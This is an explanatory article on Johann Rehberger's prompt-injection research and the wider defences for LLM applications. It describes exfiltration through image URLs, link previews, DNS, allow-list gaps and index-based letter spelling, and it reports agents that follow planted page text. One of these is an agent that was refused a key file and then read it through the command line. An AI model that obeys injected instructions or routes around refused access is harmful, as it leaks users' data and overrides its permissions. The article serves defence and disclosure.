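# Embrace The Red's influence on the security of LLM applications and agents

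## The blog, prompt injection, and how an image can leak a conversation

*Embrace The Red* is the blog of Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who also writes as wunderwuzzi. Since the spring of 2023, its main subject has been the security of LLM applications, which are products built around a large language model, such as chatbots, document assistants and coding tools. Rehberger shows how a stranger can plant text in a web page, file or email to make such a product leak its user's data or act against the user. This attack, called prompt injection, still has no complete defence more than four years after it was named.

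Rehberger came to the subject from conventional security. He set up a red team (staff who attack their employer's systems to find weaknesses before outsiders do) in Microsoft's Azure Data division, built another at Uber and later directed the one at the games company Electronic Arts, according to the Chaos Computer Club's *Speaker Profile* of him. His posts before 2023 are mostly about topics such as stolen browser cookies and password attacks, though a series from 2020 covers attacks on machine-learning models.

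A typical post on an LLM application contains a demonstration, a disclosure timeline and the vendor's response. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, for instance, uses a video and screenshots to show text on a web page taking over Microsoft's chatbot. Rehberger reported the problem to Microsoft on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had a fix. The post describes as much of the fix as he could observe from outside. Some vendors respond less helpfully. According to the software developer Simon Willison's collection of *19 posts tagged “johann-rehberger”*, xAI closed all of Rehberger's reports about its Grok chatbot as "Informational". Willison has followed the blog since May 2023, and in August 2026 he called Rehberger "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today".

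### Why a model follows text that it should only read

An LLM receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. When someone asks a document assistant to summarise a report, the application combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the report's text into a single input for the model. If a sentence in the report reads like an instruction, the model may follow it.

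Willison named prompt injection on 12 September 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples of it. Goodside had asked the model GPT-3 to translate a passage that contained a command, and GPT-3 followed the command. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form reaches a database and runs there as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never executes the data. Willison wanted the same separation for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note that it looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build on their current architecture.

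In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. He argues that a database handles commands and data differently, whereas inside an LLM there is "only ever 'next token'".

Developers use special markers to label which parts of a prompt come from the user, from a tool and from the model's own earlier reasoning, and training is supposed to give some labels more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the labels have that effect inside the model. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for identical passages wrapped in different labels, so that it could learn only the effect of the label. Then they gave the model a conversation about gardening in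 which everything, including the model's own reasoning, was labelled as user text. The classifier still rated the reasoning passages 85% likely to be reasoning and 2% likely to be user text, so style had outweighed the label. By the same mechanism, a command on a web page can gain the user's authority if it is worded as a user would word it.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) contains a proof that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in a model that represents instructions and data in one shared space, with nothing to enforce a separation between them. A different architecture could enforce that separation, and the proof would not apply to it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists candidates as research directions, including blocks of text that the model can read but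 never execute, and outside software that decides which content may authorise an action. The survey describes delimiters and role labels as useful practice, but not as a hard security boundary.

Who a prompt injection harms depends largely on who supplies the text. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person addressing the model. In September 2022, for example, a recruitment startup had a Twitter bot that replied to anyone who mentioned remote work, and strangers soon got it to promise to overthrow the president. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker's text arrives in content that the model reads for a user, such as a web page, file or email, and that user is the victim.

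Greshake, Endres and colleagues published the first academic account of indirect prompt injection, *Not what you've signed up for*, in February 2023. They called the technique "a completely uninvestigated attack vector" and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on code-completion tools. They also classified the possible harms, from data theft to prompts that spread between mailboxes like a computer worm. In one future scenario they sketched, a personal assistant reads an attacker's email, looks up private data and sends it off.

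### One request for one picture

Taking over a model is of limited use to a data thief who can't get the data out. In security, exfiltration means sending private data to an attacker, and an exfiltration channel is any route by which an application can do it. Rehberger became known for using ordinary images as an exfiltration channel.

Many chat windows display Markdown, a notation that uses a few typed characters to mark a heading, a link or an image. A Markdown image consists of a caption and a web address. When a model's answer contains one, the chat window requests the image from that address, as a browser does for images on a web page.

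In a hypothetical attack, Marta tells a chatbot her firm's budget for office chairs, PLACEHOLDER-SUM. Later in the same chat, she asks it to summarize a supplier's web page. An attacker has planted instructions in a customer review on that page, and the model follows them as if Marta had typed them. It answers with the summary, followed by a Markdown image whose address starts with the name of the attacker's server and ends with PLACEHOLDER-SUM. Marta's chat window requests the image, and the server logs the full address, as web servers routinely do. The attacker then reads the budget in the log. If the server returns a single transparent pixel, Marta sees only the summary.

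The browser makes the request when the answer appears on the screen, without her clicking on anything, so the usual advice about suspicious links does not help her. No one broke into a computer. The browser, the server and the Markdown display all worked as designed, which may be why OpenAI told Rehberger, when he reported the leak in ChatGPT, that the behavior was a feature and that the company planned no change.

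In the Bing Chat case, a comment or an advertisement on a page was enough to steal other data from the same page, and Rehberger could make the model wait two turns of conversation before it produced the image. The leak can reach only what is in the model's context, and models do not give the same output every time. In tests on ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, Roman Samoilenko found earlier prompts and code easy to extract but passwords and access keys very difficult (*New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*). The Hacker News (2026) reported in May that ChatGPT was still fetching Markdown images whose addresses came from a page it had just summarised.

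### Who found what first

Other people discovered prompt injection and its indirect form, and someone else published the image leak before Rehberger did. The security company Preamble disclosed in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) that it had privately reported prompt injection to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Willison named it. The view that the problem has no known solution is almost as old as the name. Four days after coining it, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he had no idea how to beat the attack reliably.

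Credit for the image leak belongs to Samoilenko, a software engineer whose article Willison (2023) described in a link post of the same name on 14 April 2023. Samoilenko's version already used an invisible single-pixel image with the private text in its address. Its first step was clumsy, because the victim had to copy text from the attacker's website and paste it into ChatGPT. Samoilenko also proposed the most obvious remedy, urging OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from answering with Markdown images at all.

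In his post *ChatGPT Plugins* (2023), Rehberger acknowledges that Samoilenko found the leak at the end of March and says he came across it independently a few days later. SecurityWeek also describes the two discoveries as independent. Rehberger added indirect prompt injection to the image leak. In his versions nobody has to paste anything, because Bing Chat reads the page the user has open or a plugin fetches one.

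Plugins were add-ons that let ChatGPT use outside services. They made the chatbot an agent, which is an LLM application that can call tools, for example to browse, send email or run commands. Rehberger first noticed that text on a web page could make ChatGPT start a flight search through the Expedia plugin, which wasted little more than the user's time. He then looked for a plugin with access to private data and found one from the automation company Zapier that could read a user's Gmail.

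In the demonstration he made public in May 2023, a user has ChatGPT open a web page through a browsing plugin. Instructions in the page's text make ChatGPT fetch the user's latest email through the Zapier plugin and summarize it. The browsing plugin then sends the summary out by requesting a web address that contains it. Because the data left through the browsing plugin rather than an image, blocking images in the chat window would not have prevented the leak.

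Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called this the first working proof of concept he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. Earlier demonstrations had mostly made chatbots talk like pirates or add jokes. Rehberger goes somewhat further in Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, where he claims the first complete indirect attack to exploit a "confused deputy" and steal personal data. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. In this case, ChatGPT had permission to read the mailbox, which the web page's author lacked. Rehberger again credits Willison with having discussed the idea before him. He contributed a working attack on a product in use, of roughly the kind that Greshake and colleagues had sketched a few months earlier. Zapier responded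 by requiring the user's confirmation.

### *Trust No AI*

By the end of 2024, Rehberger had catalogued his cases in *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024), which sorts them by the three properties that information security traditionally protects: confidentiality (private data stays private), integrity (nobody improperly alters information) and availability (the system works when people need it).

Confidentiality gets the most space. Rehberger lists eleven products in which he found and reported the image leak, including ChatGPT, Claude, Bing Chat, GitHub Copilot Chat and five from Google, and he calls it one of the most common vulnerabilities in LLM applications. His other confidentiality cases include link previews, which chat programs such as Slack fetch for any link in a conversation. The request for a preview can carry data out just as an image request does. In ChatGPT, an attacker could plant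 an instruction in long-term memory that kept leaking the user's later conversations. Anthropic's Claude, while controlling a desktop computer, followed instructions on a web page to download and run a hostile program.

The integrity cases involve misleading the user. A document in Google Docs could make the built-in AI display a scam message with a phone number to call. Rehberger reported this problem in June 2023, and Google had still not resolved it when he wrote. Microsoft 365 Copilot has access to the user's name and job title, so an email could carry instructions that took effect only when a particular person opened it. His availability examples are an email that Copilot refuses to summarise and a false "memory" that makes ChatGPT decline every further question.

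The paper's categories overlap, since the same memory feature appears under both confidentiality and availability. Rehberger found the same flaw in products from five companies, so it is hard to blame on a single careless team. The paper does not report how often the attacks succeed or how many real victims there were. Because Rehberger chose the products, the list cannot show what share of LLM applications had the flaw.

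He concludes that prompt injection has no deterministic solution, meaning one that works every time by design, as separating commands from data does for a database. People who accept this still disagree about what to do. One approach is to block the exfiltration channels, so that a model under an attacker's control cannot send data out. Willison and others would rather limit what an agent can do, above all by not combining private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent, a mixture he calls the lethal trifecta. Others try to make successful attacks rare by training models to ignore planted instructions and adding filters to catch them.

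## Blocking the links and images that carry data out

If Marta's chat window had blocked pictures from unknown servers, the planted review would still have taken over the model, but her browser would have sent nothing. This kind of filter is ordinary code that runs on the model's answer, so it works the same way however the attacker worded the injection.

trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* bases the case for such filters on what a defender can list. Nobody can list every way of phrasing a malicious instruction, but a company can list the few servers from which its product needs pictures. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, also argues that of the three ingredients in the lethal trifecta, the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove.

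Companies can also change a filter quickly. Google's Adam Gavish explains in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that the company updates its address filters by editing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model.

### What a filter can check

The simplest filter blocks all outside images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes one in Gemini, which also replaces links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious with a short notice. In 2023, Anthropic chose a milder fix for Claude, loading images only after the user clicks "Show Image". Rehberger called that fix imperfect but agreed that it ended the automatic leak.

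Other products still need to show some images, such as the ones Bing Chat created for users. Microsoft's fix for Bing Chat included a content security policy, in which a website tells the browser which domains it may load content from. Rehberger repeated his attack and reported on Embrace The Red that the policy limited images to four Bing domains. The browser enforces the policy, so the model's output cannot change it.

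An allow-list for an agent's tools works on the same principle, but the application enforces it. A coding agent might be allowed to contact certain domains or run certain commands freely, but need the developer's approval for anything else. A link check is finer-grained and examines each address when the model tries to use it.

Link previews need a separate remedy because the messaging app makes the request, which doesn't pass through the chatbot's filters. An app that posts to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. Rehberger pointed out this setting in August 2024, and Willison (2024) passed it on. In February 2026, the security company PromptArmor reported that OpenClaw, an agent that people use through messaging apps, was exposed to preview leaks by default on Telegram.

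### Reports and fixes, 2023 to 2025

When Rehberger began reporting image leaks, vendors disagreed about whether they were flaws. Microsoft fixed Bing Chat within ten weeks, and Anthropic fixed Claude in two. Embrace The Red's *Anthropic Claude Data Exfiltration Vulnerability Fixed* dates his report to 12 July 2023, Anthropic's confirmation to 18 July and the closing of the case to 26 July. OpenAI was still declining to fix ChatGPT at that time.

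Google was slower with NotebookLM, which answers questions about documents that a user uploads. Rehberger reported the leak privately in December 2023 and published in 2024, when it was still unfixed. Willison later added an update to *Google NotebookLM Data Exfiltration* saying that the team had deployed a fix. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot Chat, also had the flaw. On 16 June, Willison (2024) noted in *GitHub Copilot Chat* that GitHub had disabled images from untrusted domains.

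In December 2024 Rehberger announced that Anthropic had fixed a data leak through images in Claude's iOS app, nearly seventeen months after fixing it on Claude's website. ChatGPT's iOS and macOS apps also lacked a filter that its website had. Each program that displays a model's answers needs its own protection, and a company can easily overlook one.

Rehberger reported on 14 June 2025 that Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent, could leak data through image rendering. In Embrace The Red's *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering Fixed in Amp Code*, he thanks the company for fixing the problem promptly but doesn't say when it was fixed.

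The evidence that Rehberger's reports led to these fixes varies. The connection is fairly clear for Microsoft, which notified him when Bing Chat's fix was in place, and for Anthropic, which confirmed his 2023 report before acting on it. For the Claude app and Amp, he describes a private report followed by a fix. For NotebookLM and Copilot Chat, the connection is inferred from timing. Google's 2025 account of its defences thanks three outside researchers by name, but not Rehberger.

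Some vendors declined to act. xAI dismissed Rehberger's Grok reports after he had spent weeks answering its questions. Microsoft had been among the first to fix the leak. But according to the software-security company Checkmarx, Microsoft did not commit to fixing a later leak in its Copilot Chat because it did not consider it a vulnerability.

Other researchers were pressing vendors over the same flaw. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2023) describes how a writing assistant for businesses could leak a customer's uploaded files. PromptArmor reported the flaw to Writer on 29 November 2023. On 5 December Writer replied that it was not a security issue, because real customer accounts could not open websites. PromptArmor answered that paid accounts had the same flaw, heard nothing more and published on 15 December. By 19 December Writer had stopped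 displaying images and clickable links.

### How filters fail

Writer already had a content security policy when PromptArmor tested it, but the policy allowed every address belonging to Amazon's CloudFront, a content delivery service that anyone can pay to use, including an attacker. Rehberger, Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake had exploited a similar mistake in Google's chatbot Bard. Bard's policy allowed images only from Google's own domain, but Willison explains in *Hacking Google Bard* that Google lets anyone run small programs on part of that domain, and such a program could collect the data.

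ChatGPT had the longest-running case. OpenAI added a link check called url_safe in December 2023 but did not publish how it decided which addresses were safe. Rehberger worked out parts of the check by experiment and reported several ways around it in October 2024. One used a Microsoft cloud domain where anyone can rent storage and read a log of every request to it. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows that this loophole still worked ten months later. By then it exposed more data, because ChatGPT had begun to include material from a user's earlier conversations in its prompt. Rehberger asked OpenAI several times about a fix and had received no update when he published.

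The same error keeps turning up elsewhere:

- The email program Superhuman allowed images from Google's document domain, where a Google Form will store whatever arrives in a request.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, so an injection could make it upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account.
- Claude Code approved the whole of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models, as Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* records.
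- Salesforce's policy still listed a domain that had expired. Researchers bought it and received the data themselves.

A trusted service can also pass data to an attacker. Security researchers at Varonis found a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824). The victim had to click a link to Microsoft's website, and the link contained hidden instructions for Copilot's search. Copilot then wrote an image into its answer, and the browser loaded it before Microsoft's software had finished cleaning the text. The request went to Bing, which the security policy allowed, and Bing fetched the attacker's address. The Next Web reported that the attack could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and patched it in June 2026, according to TechRadar. An earlier attack on Copilot, EchoLeak, had used a Microsoft Teams link-preview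 service in much the same way.

Filters also fail when developers overlook a route by which data can leave. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can draw diagrams from short text descriptions, and Rehberger found that a diagram could include a picture from an outside server. An injection in a source file could use this to leak access keys. He reported the flaw on 30 June 2025, and Cursor resolved it on 7 July and released the repaired version on 29 July. Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE* notes that the flaw was assigned CVE-2025-54132 and officially credited to him. The repair may have been incomplete, since in October GCVE's *Cursor* (2025) listed another image leak through diagrams that affected versions well after the repaired one.

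Claude Code leaked data through DNS, the system computers use to turn a site's name into a numeric address. Anyone who owns a domain can run the DNS server for it and log the names that people look up. If a program looks up a name in that domain with a password in it, the password reaches the server even if no web page loads. Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands but ran a few without asking, including four network tools that perform such lookups. Rehberger found the list of pre-approved commands in the program's code and asked Claude to look for weaknesses, and Claude picked out the four tools.

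He reported the flaw on 26 May 2025 and Anthropic fixed it by 6 June, according to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*. The official vulnerability record, MITRE's *Claude Code's Permissive Default Allowlist Enables Unauthorized File Read and Network Exfiltration* (2025), attributes it to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands" and does not credit anyone with finding it. Anthropic had another DNS flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach. Zenity Labs' *It's Always DNS in Claude’s Sandbox* found that the sandbox blocked web traffic correctly, but only after letting DNS lookups through.

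The researcher Omer Mayraz found a way past the image restrictions in GitHub Copilot Chat that could expose private source code, an attack now known as CamoLeak. GitHub responded in August 2025 by replacing its selective filtering with a block on all images, according to VPNCentral's *Hackers exploited GitHub Copilot flaw to exfiltrate sensitive data from private repositories*.

### The Month of AI Bugs

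In August 2025 Rehberger published the Month of AI Bugs, a series of daily reports on the security of agents, most of which write and run code. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts covering fifteen named products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer. Windsurf, another code editor, appears four times.

At least five of the flaws had been fixed by the time he wrote about them: three in Amp, and the Cursor and Claude Code leaks. The wrap-up does not say how many were fixed in all. The ChatGPT loophole was open when the series began, and OpenAI tightened url_safe around then. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a conference paper based on the series, reports a total of more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities and describes responses that ranged from rapid fixes to none.

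Willison (2025), in *The Summer of Johann*, reviewed the first fifteen reports and found that "in an alarming number of cases" the vendor had left the flaw unfixed after 90 or 120 days' notice. He thought vendors could fix most of these flaws only by making their tools much less useful, and he described some of the products as "simply insecure as designed".

The cases mostly support his view. Cursor lost very little by blocking external images in its diagrams. Jules, however, could leak data through images, a tool for reading websites, and unrestricted internet access. Blocking images would have left the other routes open, and cutting off the internet would have kept Jules from looking up documentation or downloading the software a project needs. Devin could send data out through its browser, its command line or an image. Several of the other attacks got an agent to loosen its own settings,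 which an image filter doesn't prevent.

Willison's explanation fits ChatGPT's loophole less well. Removing one cloud-storage domain from a list would have had little effect on users, and OpenAI still took about ten months.

Google's record is uneven across its products. In June 2025 it described Gemini's refusal to display outside images as a protection. That November a researcher reported that Antigravity, Google's new coding tool, could leak data through images, and said that Google had marked this as intended behavior. PromptArmor found that the default allow-list for Antigravity's browser included a site where anyone can log incoming requests. On its page for bug hunters, Google listed data exfiltration among Antigravity's "known issues", which earn no reward, and said it was working on them.

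### From trusted sites to known addresses

By then, OpenAI had changed what its filter looks for. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough. Many reputable sites forward visitors to other addresses, so a link can start on a trusted site and end on an attacker's server. A strict list also produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

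ChatGPT instead checks whether the exact address already exists on the public web. OpenAI's crawler, a program that collects addresses from public pages as a search engine does, has no access to anyone's conversations. If the crawler has already collected an address, ChatGPT may load it automatically. Otherwise, ChatGPT looks for another source or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation. The crawler would not have collected an address with Marta's budget at the end, because nobody had written it before the attack.

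According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the check, now called Safe Url, also applies in the company's Atlas browser and Deep Research agent. The post cites an April 2023 piece by Rehberger when describing the early history of planting instructions in web pages, but it does not credit him with the check. He and Samoilenko had both pointed out the leak nearly three years earlier.

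In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger welcomed the new check and described how data can still get past it. An attacker whose website has 36 pages in the index can let each page stand for one letter or digit. The order in which ChatGPT opens these public, harmless addresses then spells out a secret. A choice among *n* permitted addresses carries log₂ *n* bits, so with 36 pages each request leaks about 5.2 bits, or one character. Rehberger had suggested the trick in 2023, and OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper. He proposes storing each response for a few minutes, or barring repeat visits to the same address in one session, so that an attacker could not keep reusing the same page for the same letter. His larger worry is that some of OpenAI's developers will not know the check exists and will build features without it.

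Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the filter contributes. OpenAI believes that most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url handles the rest. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested whether planted text could make a model disclose a secret it was told to protect. ChatGPT leaked the secret in none of 48 valid trials, whereas the model accessed through OpenAI's developer interface leaked it in up to 100% of trials under some attacks. The experimenters could not see inside the product, so they did not attribute the difference to any particular safeguard. Zero leaks in 48 trials is also consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 6%.

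Anthropic adopted a related rule for web_fetch, Claude's tool for opening web pages. Claude could open an address that the user had typed or that a web search had returned, but it could not compose one of its own. Willison was impressed by the design. However, the tool would also open links on pages it had already fetched, and in July 2026 Ayush Paul showed that these links could be used to leak data. He built a site whose nested links led Claude to spell out a user's details letter by letter, and recovered the user's name, home city and employer. This was essentially the leak that Rehberger had described, except that Paul could generate new pages as needed, without first getting them into an index.

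Anthropic paid no reward because it had already found the problem internally. It fixed the problem by stopping web_fetch from following links on the pages it fetches, though people routinely follow such links when they browse.

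## Limiting what an agent can do after an injection

Claude's web_fetch tool only opened web pages, and Anthropic still had to tighten its rule after Paul's attack. An agent that also sends email, runs commands and edits files has many more ways to leak data, and it can do damage without leaking anything. Some security researchers therefore assume that an injection will eventually succeed, and design the agent so that an attacker who controls the model can do little harm.

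The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance for developers, already gave this advice in its first list of risks for LLM applications. It told developers to treat the model as an untrusted user and give it only the access its job requires (OWASP, 2023).

The main argument for limiting what an agent can do is that attackers can keep trying. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. An attacker whose first email fails can reword it and send another, but no wording can extract data from an agent that has no means of sending it.

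### The lethal trifecta

An agent has the lethal trifecta when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Untrusted content is any text or image an attacker could get into the model's input. External communication covers anything that can make a web request, and even a link the user might click. Willison warns that an attacker can easily trick an agent with all three into handing over its user's data, but the theft fails if any one of the three is missing.

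Suppose Marta gives an agent full access to her work mailbox, so that it can read new mail, search old messages and send replies. A stranger writes to the agent, claiming that Marta wants her password-reset emails forwarded to another address. The agent has everything it needs to comply. Marta could prevent the theft in three ways, each of which makes the agent less useful:

- **No external communication.** The agent sorts, summarises and drafts, but Marta sends every reply herself, so it can't answer a routine enquiry overnight. It also has to lose the ability to load images, open links or invite outsiders to meetings, since each of these can carry data.
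- **No untrusted content.** The agent reads only messages from approved colleagues. It is then no help with suppliers, customers or anyone new. Colleagues also forward strangers' emails, so some untrusted text would still get through.
- **No private data.** The agent works in a separate mailbox for public enquiries and can't see Marta's own messages, calendar or files. It can answer strangers unaided, but it can't check what Marta promised a customer last month. Enquiries contain personal details too, so one customer might still extract another's.

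Most people would probably lose least with the first option. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* uses a similar example, an assistant that only needs to summarise email but has a plugin that can also send it. OWASP (2024) suggests choosing a plugin that can only read, logging in with read-only permission, or making the user review and send each draft. With any of these, the assistant can still read mail from strangers, which it needs to do to be useful.

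Requiring approval works only if the software recognises every action that sends data. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser on its user's behalf, asked for confirmation before submitting a form. In February 2025 Rehberger got around this with a web page that transmits text as it is typed, as Willison describes. Rehberger got Operator to copy a private email address from a site where the user was logged in and type it into the page, which sent the address before Operator reached the step that needed confirmation.

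People can also assemble the trifecta without noticing. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to LLM applications, encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. Even a single tool can provide all three parts. GitHub's own MCP server could read private code and public bug reports, which anyone can file, and it could publish proposed changes. Willison notes that vendors had promptly fixed almost all the leaks he had collected in their own products, usually by closing the exfiltration channel. They cannot do that when users combine tools themselves.

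Avoiding the trifecta protects against data theft but little else. An assistant that can't send anything could still delete Marta's mail or put a scammer's phone number in a summary.

### How much of this came from Rehberger

To show how common the problem was, Willison listed 17 products in which it had appeared. His tag page for Rehberger credits him with seven of them: ChatGPT Plugins, NotebookLM, GitHub Copilot Chat, Google AI Studio, Grok, Claude's iOS app and ChatGPT Operator. Rehberger also attacked an eighth, Google Bard, together with Thacker and Greshake. Several of the remaining cases were other people's work, including Samoilenko's ChatGPT leak and PromptArmor's reports on Writer and Slack.

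Rehberger supplied at least eight of the 17 examples, more than anyone else whose work is known to be on the list. Willison had the idea of reducing them to three capabilities, which gives users a test they can apply to an agent without understanding any particular attack.

In August 2025 Rehberger coined the term "AI Kill Chain", which Willison says was inspired by his own trifecta. The chain begins with a prompt injection, which turns the agent into a confused deputy that uses its legitimate access on the attacker's behalf. Finally, the agent calls a tool without anyone approving the call.

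This covers harm that the trifecta leaves out. Devin, a coding agent, had a tool for making a program on its machine reachable from the internet. Rehberger showed that an injection could trigger the tool, giving an attacker a way into the machine. The attack did not require Devin to send out any private data.

A person who has to approve each tool call can stop an attack at its last step, but only if they read the requests. Rehberger doubts that organisations will keep doing this. In a December 2025 essay that Willison quotes, he applies Diane Vaughan's idea of the "normalization of deviance", in which an organisation that ignores a safety rule without consequences comes to see ignoring it as normal. He thinks companies are dropping human oversight of AI in this way because "it worked last time".

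### Embrace The Red in OWASP's lists

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks the main security risks for developers. Version 1.1, from October 2023, contains eight references to Embrace The Red. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, has five references in its first six entries.

| Entry | References in 2023 (v1.1) | References in 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 3 (LLM01) | 2 (LLM01) |
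| Insecure output handling, later "improper" | 2 (LLM02) | 2 (LLM05) |
| Insecure plugin design | 2 (LLM07) | No such entry |
| Excessive agency | 1 (LLM08) | 1 (LLM06) |

The eight references in 2023 point to only four posts. Four of the eight go to one post, Rehberger's account of stealing email through ChatGPT plugins, which the list cites under three different titles. The five later references also go to posts from 2023, so they seem to be carried over from the earlier edition and are little help in judging the influence of his many reports to vendors since then.

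Both editions include the image leak as an example of prompt injection. The instructions are in a web page the user wants summarised, which is closer to Rehberger's version than to Samoilenko's. But neither edition gives a source for the scenario, and both also cite Samoilenko's article and the paper by Greshake and colleagues.

The references show that OWASP's contributors knew Rehberger's posts and thought them useful to developers, but not that the list would have been different without him. OWASP names Rehberger among the contributors to the 2023 list, so he may have suggested some of the references himself. Nearly 500 experts in the group proposed 43 threats and voted in several rounds to reduce them to ten. Prompt injection was already well known by then and would very likely have made the list anyway.

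In 2023, OWASP wrote that there was no foolproof way to prevent prompt injection within the model. The 2025 edition is slightly less definite, saying it is "unclear" whether foolproof methods exist.

OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its top 10 risks for LLM applications in August, drawing on hundreds of experts and thousands of recorded incidents. The list links its risks to those in OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Prompt injection is still first, followed by the disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. ReversingLabs notes that excessive agency was sixth in the previous edition. Its rise suggests that OWASP's experts now worry more about how much an agent can do.

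Improper output handling, the entry that covers unsafe display of Markdown, fell from fifth to tenth. Cyber Security News says the drop does not mean the flaw has gone away, and that prompt injections and data disclosures now dominate the incident records. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that relatively few recorded incidents involved prompt injection. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless data disclosures make up most of Cyber Security News's combined total.

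If the count of prompt injection incidents really is low, the experts ranked it well above what the incidents alone would justify. They may have been right, because successful attacks could easily be missing from the records. Someone in Marta's position sees an ordinary summary and wouldn't know there was anything to report.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Besides removing capabilities, developers can follow a rule that Willison quotes from *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a 2025 paper that describes six ways to build a safer agent. The rule is that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

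One way to follow the rule is to fix the agent's actions before it reads anything untrusted. If Marta asks the agent to send her manager a summary of today's mail, it commits to reading the mail and sending one message to the manager's address. A stranger's email then can't add another recipient, though it can still distort the summary because its text is part of what the agent summarises.

A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible. Marta might want to tell her agent to read a supplier's email and do whatever it asks, within reason. An agent with a fixed plan can't do that, because the necessary steps depend on what the supplier wrote. Many of the jobs people want agents to do also depend on what the agent reads along the way.

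CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, separates control from data more thoroughly. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model processes the untrusted material but has no tools and can only return information such as a date or a name. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks the source of each piece of information, so it can block the sending of a confidential file to an address from a stranger's email, even if an injection fully controls the second model's output.

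Willison had proposed a simpler division of this kind, the Dual LLM pattern, in April 2023. OWASP's entries on excessive agency cite it alongside Rehberger's post on the confused deputy, so developers who look up the problem there also find one of the early remedies. CaMeL takes more work for developers to use because someone has to decide which information may go where, and rules that are too strict will block legitimate work.

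Meta's Agents Rule of Two is easier to apply. It allows an agent working without human supervision to have at most two of three properties: processing untrusted input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change things or communicate externally. The third property is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta. Deleting mail counts as a change, so Marta's assistant would need her approval to delete messages as well as to send them.

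The rule still permits some harm. It allows an agent with no access to anything sensitive to read strangers' messages and post replies on a public website, yet an injection could make that agent post a scam. The rule also depends on human supervision whenever a job needs all three properties, which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

Willison thinks that neither CaMeL nor the design patterns help people who connect ready-made tools themselves, because they don't control how the agent works inside. He advises them to avoid the trifecta altogether.

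### Sandboxes

Coding agents are especially hard to restrict because they need to run commands, and a command line can do almost anything the user's account can. A sandbox lets them run commands but limits the files and networks those commands can reach.

Google's Antigravity shows why limits have to apply to the whole agent rather than to individual tools. By default, its file-reading tools refused to open certain files, including one that held access keys. In PromptArmor's test, the agent was refused access to that file, then turned to the command line to read it. A sandbox without the keys would have stopped both attempts.

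Sandboxes and similar barriers fail when their boundaries are wrong. Anthropic's MCP server for files was supposed to keep an agent inside approved folders, but it only checked how a folder's path began, so a neighbouring folder whose name started with the same characters as an approved one could pass. Rehberger and Elad Beber reported the flaw independently.

Network limits are just as easy to get wrong. OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that runs in the cloud, offered a list of approved sites from which it could download common software. Willison reports that the list included a Microsoft domain on which anyone can rent a server. Rehberger used that domain to take control of an agent from outside. Blocking all network access would have prevented this, but Codex could not then have downloaded software.

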